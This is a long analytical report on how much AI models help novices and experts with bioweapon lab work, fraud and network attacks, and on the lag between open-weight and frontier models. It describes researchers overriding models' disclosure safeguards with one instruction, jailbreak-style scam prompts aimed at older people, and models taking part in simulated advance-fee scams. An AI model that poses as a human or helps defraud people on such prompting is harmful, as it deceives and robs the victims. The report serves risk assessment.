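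Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval is wide enough that the models could have cut a novice's chances to a quarter or more than doubled them. But the 95% interval for the difference between the rates runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better, which rules out both the gain the team had planned for and the smaller one that forecasters had predicted.

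A gain of 7 points could still matter. If 1,000 people like these volunteers tried, it would mean 70 more of them completing the core sequence. The number of additional weapons would depend on steps that the trial left out. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, chose their materials from a list, and did the tasks separately instead of as one project. The gain on the whole project could therefore be much smaller than 7 points. Models might also help with the missing steps, but the trial didn't test this.

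Because so few people finished, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It did this after seeing the data, which makes the result weaker evidence than the planned comparison. By this estimate, AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. (It is a coincidence that both intervals end at 2.62.)

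The team takes the upper limit to mean that effects above about 2.6 times are unlikely. How reassuring this is depends on the baseline, since the same limit would allow a rise from 5% to 13% or from 30% to 79%. The limit is not informative for growing cells, because 55.3% of the internet group succeeded and no model could have doubled that rate.

Growing cells was also the task where AI seemed to help most. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded, on average about six days sooner than the other group. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% with AI against 62.5% without), but that comparison excludes people who dropped out or attended less, and it is one of several the team made.

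For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step. The exception was finishing the DNA assembly, for which the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner but got them right no more often than the other group.

The volunteers sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but the heaviest users were no more successful at growing cells than the others. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group became more confident that models would have helped them. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do a procedure may teach some laboratory skills better than text can.

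### The same generation of models on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, using eight sets of problems relevant to biological weapons. All the work was done on a computer ("in silico"). Ten participants from subjects like philosophy and English worked through written questions for two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or without.

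One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, created by SecureBio, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from biotechnology. Its questions ask what has gone wrong in a virology experiment or what to do next. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. On their written tests the lists had four to ten statements, so a blind guess would be right between one time in 16 and one time in 1,024. This is why even experts get low scores. In 2025, the leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions within their own specialities.

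Novices scored 5.1% on this test with only the internet and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22.2% for experts with the internet. On a similar test about working with particular pathogens, AI raised the novices' score from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. These comparisons may overstate how well novices did relative to experts, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while novices had generous time limits, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

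Across all eight sets, novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. Its 95% interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so the study leaves little doubt that AI helped on these tests.

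The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of the novices using AI. Some of the novices evidently rejected good answers or asked poor questions. This gap offers limited reassurance, because a novice could close much of it by copying the model's answer. For a task that consists of giving an answer, a model's own score is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a novice could get from it.

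People with AI did no better on one set of problems, a long virology task. They scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The organisers had given both groups the published paper on which the task was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for information and left the models with little to add. The result is hard to interpret because the organisers also accidentally omitted part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If the explanation is right, much of the uplift on other tests came from finding the right source, and an attacker who already knows where to look would gain less from AI.

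### Why the two results can differ

Differences in the models used can't explain most of the gap between the studies. Both gave participants OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though only 11% of the participants in the computer study used Opus 4. The same generation of models gave a large uplift on one kind of task and no measurable uplift in completing another.

Part of the gap comes from how the studies express their results. As a ratio, the gain from AI was about 3.5 on the computer tests and 1.25 on growing cells. In percentage points, the gains were similar, at about 12 and 13.5. The ratios differ so much because almost nobody could answer the test questions without AI, while more than half of the internet group could grow cells.

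But the core sequence had a low baseline too, and there the models produced no visible improvement. A novice answering a test question can give the model the whole problem and copy its answer. In the laboratory, the novice has to carry out the advice correctly, notice when something looks wrong, and then do the same for the next task. A wrong suggestion there can waste days of work, while on a test it spoils only one answer.

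Even without AI, the laboratory volunteers had unlimited attempts over eight weeks and could learn from each failure, whereas someone guessing at a virology question gets no such feedback. Some participants in the computer study also had experience testing or prompting language models, while the laboratory volunteers had only their short training.

The two studies' results are consistent because they measured uplift on different kinds of task, and an attacker would need to do both. How much the computer study matters depends on whether lack of knowledge or lack of practical skill stops most people, and neither study tested that.

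### Newer models and more skilled people

Models have improved considerably since mid-2025. The largest gain in the computer study was on a design task from *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step problems that need both biology and programming. Novices scored 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without it. In the benchmark's full results, published in June 2026, leading models working alone matched or exceeded human experts. This progress should increase uplift on computer work. It might also help people avoid the wrong sequences and materials that held back Hong and colleagues' volunteers, but the benchmark gains don't show by how much.

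Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on the trial from the summer of 2025 for evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks. That trial's upper limit of 7 points applies to models that are now more than a year old.

There also seems to be no laboratory trial with experts, or even people with some laboratory training. Such people may be the most likely to benefit, like the practitioner in the invented break-in example. They already have the practical skills that the novices lacked, so advice on planning and troubleshooting might be what they are missing.

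The evidence on experts comes from written work, in trials that two companies ran on their own models. In 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic ran a similar trial with 33 participants who had doctorates in biology for its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Participants with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 for their plans, significantly higher than the 0.37 scored by those with only the internet, although the evaluators judged none of the plans fully workable.

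Developers can't always tell how much uplift their models give. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction, as Zhang notes in the taxonomy of attackers described earlier. Anthropic also warned that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible with current methods. A state programme employs trained staff, so no trial with undergraduates, however large, could settle whether a model would help such a programme.

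### Open models on the same tests

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, contains the most thorough comparison in biology of an open model with a frontier model. Wallace and colleagues used four tests of their own and four from SecureBio, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The results below are for a version they had further trained to be as dangerous as possible.

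| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

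OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so an open model caught up with it on SecureBio's tests in about four months, but still trailed it on three out of four of OpenAI's own tests. Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already get from open models, since another open model scored about as well on most of their tests. They did not have SecureBio's results for Kimi K2 or Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking because those models came out too late.

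The extra training helped in biology partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at the tasks. But gpt-oss still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the team had created training examples for that skill. Finding errors is close to what the laboratory volunteers needed, so this is some evidence that open models were weakest where novices most needed help.

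OpenAI had also removed about half of the biology material from several of the datasets it used to train gpt-oss. This didn't noticeably weaken the model, which did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way. A developer hoping to stop an open model from catching up on knowledge tests would need to do more than this.

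The comparison with o3 was already out of date when OpenAI published it. In July the company had released ChatGPT Agent, which it was treating as High in biology, a level o3 had not reached. So gpt-oss had roughly matched April's frontier model on some tests, but OpenAI had since released one that it judged possibly dangerous.

For 2026, the published evidence is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both research and weapons. Opus 4.7 refused hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete that benchmark with it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said the most capable models are not necessarily the ones that pose the most risk.

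That remark fits the definition of a widely available model, but the evaluation doesn't establish a date for task parity, because "a few months" is too vague and a comparison with a model that refuses requests measures that model's safeguards as well as its knowledge.

CAISI published its own assessment in July. It judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, and, like AISI, judged it level with Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. CAISI's main findings on biology concern safeguards and don't identify a frontier model with equivalent biology ability. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

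Closed models may not have been much harder to use for this purpose. In the computer study, 89.6% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards on mid-2025 models, all from major developers. If the tests had been real weapons work, those closed models would have counted as widely available, and there would have been no delay to measure. The models probably answered the test questions more readily than they would a real attacker's requests, because many of the questions resemble ordinary research problems.

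### Equal and small, or equal and large

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and o3 was among the models in both studies with people. If equal test scores meant equal uplift, gpt-oss would have given novices a large gain on virology questions and anything from a loss to a gain of 7 points on the core laboratory sequence. It would have reached task parity with o3 in both cases.

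The same test scores fit two situations, which call for different responses from a defender. If o3 gave novices too little help in the laboratory to be dangerous, the adaptation window for novice laboratory work had not yet begun, so an open model that matched o3 didn't end it. If o3 gave enough help, the window lasted about four months and ended when the open model matched o3.

The hacking evidence mostly avoids this problem, because the models did the work alone. In biology, the frontier model's uplift has to be measured in a trial with people, and in the only large laboratory trial it couldn't be distinguished from zero. This also prevents a direct test of parity, because a margin set as a fraction of the frontier model's uplift makes no sense if that uplift may be zero or negative. Even for growing cells, where the models seemed to add 13.5 points, showing that an open model keeps at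 least half of the gain would take almost 600 people in each group, more than seven times as many as the trial had.

Equal scores may not mean equal uplift either. Wallace and colleagues mention that tests can miss differences in how easy models are to run and how often they make things up. Invented answers would hinder a novice who can't spot them more than they would hinder an expert. The ability to reason about photographs may matter too, since Epoch AI found open models further behind in this than in general ability. In the laboratory trial, though, people who uploaded more images did no better at growing cells, so this difference might not affect the result.

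Hong and colleagues' trial also does not help convert test scores into uplift, because volunteers could switch freely between models and the trial gives a single result for all the models together. Uplift could stay flat until models reach some level of ability and then rise steeply, for instance once they stop making the mistakes that ruined the DNA assembly.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trails the frontier by a few months on biology tasks. It may be near the level of Anthropic's February 2026 model, for which Anthropic couldn't rule out dangerous uplift to state programmes. It is unknown whether either model gives people, especially experts, enough help to be dangerous. Under the three-outcome rule, defenders should treat the window for trained people as possibly closed. The case for novices is weaker, and it relies on a trial of models that the best open models of 2026 have probably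 overtaken.

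## Fraud: a task on which weaker models may already be enough

Large numbers of people with little training already commit fraud without help from AI. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) cites an estimate by UN investigators that gangs in Southeast Asia and elsewhere have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked workers to run online scams. The baseline is therefore much higher than for a novice trying to break into a network or make a virus, so a better model has less room to improve on it.

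In a typical scam, the fraudster finds victims, writes to them, keeps a conversation going, poses as someone else and moves the money out of reach. Saturation, the point beyond which a better model no longer improves success, may occur at some of these stages but not others.

### Finding victims

Some fraudsters need information about a particular person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool in which OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for a named person and wrote a profile, usually after reading two to five sources. The information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and the profile was wrong for 4% of participants.

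Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, did the same with open-weight models on their own machines, starting with only an email address for each person. They targeted about 7,700 people at a university and found public information on 3,310. They read only the first five search results for each address, so a more thorough search might have found more. But people with a low or medium amount of public information clicked on the emails most often, so a richer profile doesn't seem to make an email more successful.

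Other fraudsters need to contact many strangers. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from compounds that run romance-baiting scams, in which a fraudster befriends someone online over weeks and then steers them to a fake investment platform. Workers send "wrong number" texts or set up dating profiles with identities bought for $70 to $100. They ask early on about the person's job, city and investing experience, and drop anyone who has little money or keeps expressing doubts. Any recent model could probably do this sorting. The number of messages matters more than the sender's skill, so this stage looks close to saturated.

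### Writing the message

Three experiments compared how many recipients clicked the link in phishing emails written by AI and in those written by people. The first, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), compared GPT-4's emails with those of people who followed rules for making a message credible and relevant.

| Study | Model that wrote the emails | Ordinary or generic phishing | Emails by AI | Emails by people |
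|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | GPT-4 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Open models, run locally | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

AI appears to have caught up with human experts between the first study and the second, but this is partly because the click rate for the experts' emails fell from at least 69% to 54%. Heiding and colleagues' experts also sent everyone in their group the same invitation to join a research project, while the AI wrote each person a separate email based on the profile it had made of them. With about 25 people in each group, a tie is compatible with a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points in either direction.

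In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, messages that people wrote individually for each recipient got more than twice as many clicks as those written by the open models, so better writing still helps at this stage. It is less certain that a better model would help, because the team didn't test a frontier model. They also didn't refine their prompts, and they regard their result as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

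How much the shortfall matters depends on the crime. A criminal who needs one click from a company with 200 employees is almost certain to get it even with generic emails. At a firm of 20 people who decide independently, the chance of at least one click is about 55% with generic emails, 88% with the open models' emails and over 99% with the human-written ones.

A fraudster who earns money from each victim cares about the number of clicks, which is 39, 100 or 242 per thousand emails. The open models' emails get 100 and cost about three cents each, so the fraudster could match the human writers' 242 by sending 2.4 times as many. That would cost about seven cents for each email that a person would have had to research and write. Better writing matters most when only one target is worth deceiving, such as the person who approves a company's payments.

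### Holding a conversation

Most of the work in a romance-baiting scam is conversation. In one division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues examined, 87% of the staff only made contact and built trust. The team tested whether a model could build trust too. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were both people. One was a university employee with six hours' training in scammers' methods. The other was a program built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o in a supporting role, which sent short messages, added typos and waited minutes before replying.

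On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more than the human partners on standard questionnaires (p = 0.007).

The percentages correspond to ten and four of the 22 people. Each person got both requests, so the appropriate test compares each person's two answers. It gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many people agreed to both. The two partners also recommended different apps, and a real operator has months of practice that the human partners lacked. The result is reasonable evidence that a model from early 2025 was at least as good as briefly trained people. The team tested only one AI system, so the result can't show whether a weaker model would have done as well.

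Squire, of the security company F-Secure, tested ten models from late 2026 on a much simpler scam, in which a seller on a marketplace site offers free patio furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance, and never delivers. Each model played both the seller and the buyer in 120 conversations, 30 for each of four types of buyer.

The buyer paid in 61% of the 1,200 conversations, usually by the third turn. When the seller went along with the task, the buyer paid 93% of the time with Kimi K3, 87% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 85% with GLM-5.3, 75% with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro and 74% with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Judging by its name, the Qwen model has 27 billion parameters, a size that fits on a gaming graphics card. Running both sides of every conversation cost at most $18 in total, or about 2.5 cents per payment.

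The experiment can't establish that this is saturation, though it looks like it. Squire set out to measure whether models are willing to run a scam, not how good they are at it. Three of the four buyers had instructions to pay once the seller met fairly ordinary conditions, so nearly every willing model succeeded with them. The same model also played both seller and buyer, so the buyer changed whenever the seller did.

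The fourth buyer is more informative. It wouldn't send money to strangers without signs of a real, findable person, such as a phone number. Kimi K3 got paid in 19 of 30 conversations with this buyer, GLM-5.3 in 12 and Qwen in one. The successful models invented names and phone numbers. A criminal could supply those in the instructions, so much of the gap between Kimi and Qwen might disappear in practice. GPT-6.1 Sol Pro got nothing from this buyer because it agreed to take payment on delivery in 29 of the 30 conversations.

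### Persuasion as a stand-in for fraud

Experiments on persuasion are much larger and involve real people. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, published in *Science* later that year), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that of a control group.

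Larger models were more persuasive, but ten times as much training computation added only about 1.6 points. Additional training aimed at persuasion did more. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg concluded that very small, widely available models can be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

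The method makes this less clear-cut. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on more than 56,000 conversations chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The small open model therefore matched GPT-4o partly with GPT-4o's help. The team also tried training the open models on the 9,000 most persuasive conversations, without an outside judge, but this added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. A criminal might be able to use an open model as the judge, but the experiment didn't test that.

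A newer frontier model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted opinions by 11.8 points, almost 3 more than the improved Llama. Persuasive ability therefore doesn't seem to have reached a ceiling, though training a smaller model specifically to persuade can make up for much of its disadvantage in size.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments on how far AI can exceed human persuaders. In them, 6,923 people talked with a human or an AI persuader without being told which it was. The AI persuaders, all closed models, moved opinions 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the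 average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage came from writing long replies quickly. It averaged 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A fraudster posing as a human has to keep to human length and speed too, which is why Gressel and colleagues' program sent messages of 10 to 30 words. The AI would therefore probably lose its advantage over experts in a romance scam. But few gangs can hire elite debaters, and a model that matches them for a few cents would be much better than a coerced worker with a script.

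In other ways, persuasion is a rougher guide to fraud. The participants were paid to take part, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas a fraud victim can stop replying at any time. They could give up at most £1, which would go to a real charity. The experiments also measured the average effect across all participants, while fraudsters look for the few people who are unusually trusting or lonely. A model's persuasion score is some evidence of how convincing its conversation is, but it can't be used to calculate how many victims would pay.

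### Posing as someone else, and moving the money

It takes very little effort to get a model to pose as a human in text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o have safeguards meant to make them admit to being AI, but Gressel and colleagues overrode these with a single instruction that told the models to have a realistic conversation without revealing that they were AI.

Voice and video fraud also depends on speech and image models, so general benchmark scores and the text experiments above don't measure it well. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers routinely use face-swapping software to "verify" who they are in brief video calls. For telephone scams, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, a system by Figueiredo and colleagues that connects a language model to a synthetic voice and a phone line. In controlled experiments, ViKing obtained sensitive information from people at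 substantial rates. None of this evidence compares open models with frontier ones, so it is unknown whether better models still raise success at this stage.

The final stage is different because much of it isn't conversation. Romance-baiting gangs need ways to launder the proceeds and a fake investment platform, which one trafficked worker said costs a little over $200, source code included. A model adds little to either. A better model could help with the persuasion, which calls for improvising and reading the victim's emotions. For now, gangs hand victims over to senior staff at this point because one mistake can waste weeks of work.

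Banks can also stop a payment regardless of how convincing the conversation was. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, interviewed an 85-year-old retired doctor who had clicked on one of their test emails. His bank had recently declined a transaction that would have lost him money in a real scam.

### What fraudsters use and what limits them

Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI in mid-2024, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish their writing, translate messages and draft replies from the chat history. Thirty reached it through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. That concern would not apply to an open model run on the gang's own machines, so these workers were probably choosing among online services.

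The main obstacle to full automation was price, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than model use. That may be changing. Squire's conversations cost about 1.5 cents each, although they were far shorter than a romance scam that lasts weeks. If price is what holds gangs back, a cheap open model could give them more uplift than an expensive frontier model that converses better.

Developers' own reports also show that fraudsters use closed models. Anthropic (2025) lists a romance scam bot, a store for stolen payment cards, a service that supplies synthetic identities and a criminal who profiled victims from stolen data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. The people behind them used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and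 only one case, of illicit distillation, involved the more capable Fable or Mythos-class models.

This is weak evidence that fraudsters don't need the best models. Both of the more capable lines appeared only partway through the period, and Anthropic limits access to Mythos. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, and it can't see what criminals do with other companies' models or with open ones.

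Safeguards have been a partial obstacle at most. Heiding and Lermen asked six models from 2025 to write scam messages aimed at older people, using four kinds of prompt, such as a false claim to be doing research. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with one or more kinds of prompt. They then sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 of them clicked on a link. Meta's AI got 8 clicks from 91 emails, Claude got 1 from 22 and DeepSeek got none from 40, but there were far too few clicks to rank the models.

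Romance scams are even harder for text filters to catch, because each message is friendly and harmless on its own. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular filters, and none of the conversations were flagged. Squire's results show that safeguards in the model itself can work. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused every time to play the seller, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually let the buyer pay on delivery. But GPT-6.1 Sol Pro took the money in 90 of its 120 conversations without any jailbreak.

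Loss figures can't be used to tell how much any of this has mattered. Heiding and Lermen cite the FBI's count of nearly $4.9 billion in online fraud losses reported by Americans aged 60 and over in 2024, from more than 147,000 victims, or about $33,000 each. They also cite data from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, showing that this age group's reports of high-loss impersonation scams rose more than fourfold between 2020 and 2024. But ChatGPT did not exist in 2020, and the compounds were expanding with forced labour over the same period. To attribute part of the losses to AI, investigators would need to know which scams used a model, which model it was, and how many victims would have paid anyway.

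### Did fraud reach parity before general scores did?

Only two of these studies compared open models with frontier models on people. Heiding and Lermen's study got too few clicks to rank the models. In the other, on political persuasion, an open model with 8 billion parameters was as persuasive as a frontier model with far greater general ability. This suggests that frontier-level persuasion reached small, cheap models sooner than frontier-level general ability did, which matters to a fraudster with one computer and little money. It doesn't prove that open models as a whole reached parity on persuasion first, because the much larger Llama 3.1 405B already matched the best closed models on Epoch AI's general index in mid-2024.

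For phishing emails and long conversations, there is no date to compare. Czybik and colleagues tested open models but no frontier model, and Gressel and colleagues tested closed models but no open one. Heiding and Lermen sent emails from both kinds of model to the same population, but existing studies suggest such an experiment would need several thousand recipients to settle the question for phishing emails.

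The delay between closed and open models may also matter less for fraud than for hacking. The insiders said gangs used ChatGPT directly, when OpenAI's models were among the best available. The safeguards evidently didn't stop them, so there may have been almost no adaptation window for ordinary written scams. Under the three-outcome rule, defenders should treat the window as closed for mass emails and text conversations, and as possibly closed for voice and video impersonation. The rule barely applies to moving the money, because models provide little of what fraudsters need for that.

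## Why parity on a task can come later or earlier than parity on general scores

If all you know is that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months in general ability, it is reasonable to guess that they will also take about four months to become as useful to hackers as a given frontier model, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others.

Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and compared the rankings pair by pair. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Rankings agreed almost as closely across subjects as within a subject. The ranking on the general index correlated more strongly with those on individual benchmarks, with a median of 0.90, though Epoch calculates the index from those same benchmarks.

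### One factor behind many benchmarks

Psychologists found this pattern in people long ago. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, and Spearman called the tests' shared factor *g*. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) connects *g* to claims about general AI and stresses that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities.

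Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such a factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum uncorrelated with it that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The largest component captured about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general ability. One other component was borderline significant, and the rest were no larger than random data would produce.

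About half the variation is therefore left unexplained, and most of it looks like noise. If general ability decided everything, an open model that matched a frontier model from four months earlier on general scores would also match it on every task, however hard or long. Parity on a task would then always come on the same date as parity on general scores.

Epoch filled many gaps in the dataset from similar entries, which probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than they are. None of the twelve benchmarks that carry 80% of the weight tests hacking, laboratory work or fraud. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, earlier studies also disagree on the number of factors, with Burnell and colleagues (2023) finding three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and Ilić (2023) finding one.

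A more important problem is that a factor can predict scores well and still predict dates badly. Epoch AI warns that benchmark scores correlate more strongly when the models span a wide range of release dates, because models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test. Estimating the delay, however, requires comparing models released a few months apart.

A rough calculation shows that the lag in one field can differ from the general lag by months, even when ability in that field correlates closely with general ability. The general index runs from about 122 for the GPT-4 of June 2023 to about 158 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Suppose that models are spread evenly over those 36 points, and that a model's ability in one field typically differs from its general ability by 4 points in either direction. The correlation between general ability and ability in that field would still be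 about 0.93. But the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so 4 points equal almost three and a half months of progress. A general lag of four months could easily be one month or seven in a particular field.

Measured lags on hacking differ from lags on general ability by a few months, in both directions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model six months behind the frontier overall but only four months behind on hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for its successor, GLM-5.3, than the four months that Epoch AI found for general ability in early 2026. The two comparisons cover different models and months, so they don't contradict each other.

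The borderline component may help explain why a model's abilities in different fields diverge. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents, such as by operating a computer, and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI takes this pattern as slight evidence for a "contingent" world, in which abilities are unrelated and rise together only because developers invest in improving all of them, over a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability improves everything. In a deep world, parity on general scores would reliably show when every dangerous capability had spread, but in a contingent one, parity on hacking would come when an open developer decided to invest in it.

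### Long tasks

The usual explanation for late task parity is that small errors compound over many steps. The figures here are each model's chance of completing each stage of an invented five-stage network attack.

| Stage | Frontier model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Survey the network | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Find a flaw | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Write an exploit | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Move to other machines | 0.80 | 0.75 |
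| Get the data out | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average of the stages | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| All five stages | 0.17 | 0.07 |

A benchmark that averaged the stages would put the open model 7 points behind the frontier model, at 90% of its score, but the open model succeeds at the whole attack less than half as often.

Most of that shortfall comes from the exploit stage. If the open model could write exploits as well as the frontier model, its chance of completing the attack would rise from 7% to 15%, despite remaining slightly weaker at the last two stages. An open model that fell short by 7 points at every stage would have the same average of 0.65 but succeed 10% of the time. For a given average, the chance of completing the attack is highest when the stages are equally reliable. An open model that managed 0.71 at every stage would succeed 18% of the time and beat the frontier model despite a lower average.

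The bottom row assumes independence, meaning that a model is as likely to pass each stage during a full attack as when it attempts that stage alone from a clean start. The real chance of completing an attack could be lower, because the model inherits its own earlier mistakes, or higher, because successes cluster on networks that are easier at every stage. If they clustered completely, so that a model that passed the hardest stage always passed the others, the frontier model would succeed 50% of the time and the open model 25%, still only half as often.

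Models can also try again. If each model got two independent attempts at every stage, the chances would be 57% and 31%. Help Net Security reports that the two models that succeeded in the Zero Energy test formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Models that recover from failure in this way will do much better than the simple multiplication suggests.

The compounding of errors over many steps doesn't by itself lengthen the lag. If an open model were an exact copy of the frontier model of four months earlier, it would be four months behind on every stage and on the whole attack. More steps do widen the gap in success rates on any given day. Over 32 steps, a model that passes each step 95% of the time finishes 19% of its runs, while one that passes each step 90% of the time finishes 3%. But the lag grows only if the open model is further behind on some necessary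 stage than it is on average, or if it fails at long tasks for reasons that tests of single stages can't detect.

Open models seem to be further behind on long tasks. AISI measured a lag for GLM-5.2 that was almost three months longer on the 32-step network attack than on short exercises. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 made partial progress on ExploitBench but never finished an exploit. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that in tests by Vals, the DeepSeek model matched or slightly beat OpenAI's on some tasks and fell clearly behind only on the harder network. But Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once, only about three months after a frontier model first did.

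The pattern therefore has reasonable support, but its cause is still a conjecture. AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. Testers could find out by starting each model at every stage, with the earlier stages already complete, and multiplying the success rates. If the product matched the success rate for full runs, weak stages would explain the shortfall, but if full runs succeeded less often than that, the problem would be planning or memory.

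### Public benchmarks and copied answers

Parity on a task sometimes only looks late because parity on general scores came too early. Developers of open-weight models may tune them to well-known public benchmarks, which raises their general scores more than their capabilities.

The best evidence is from CAISI (2026), which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model was about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. It was about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which was fixed in advance and includes tests that aren't public. The choice of tests changed the estimated lag by about six months, more than most of the differences between general and task-specific lags.

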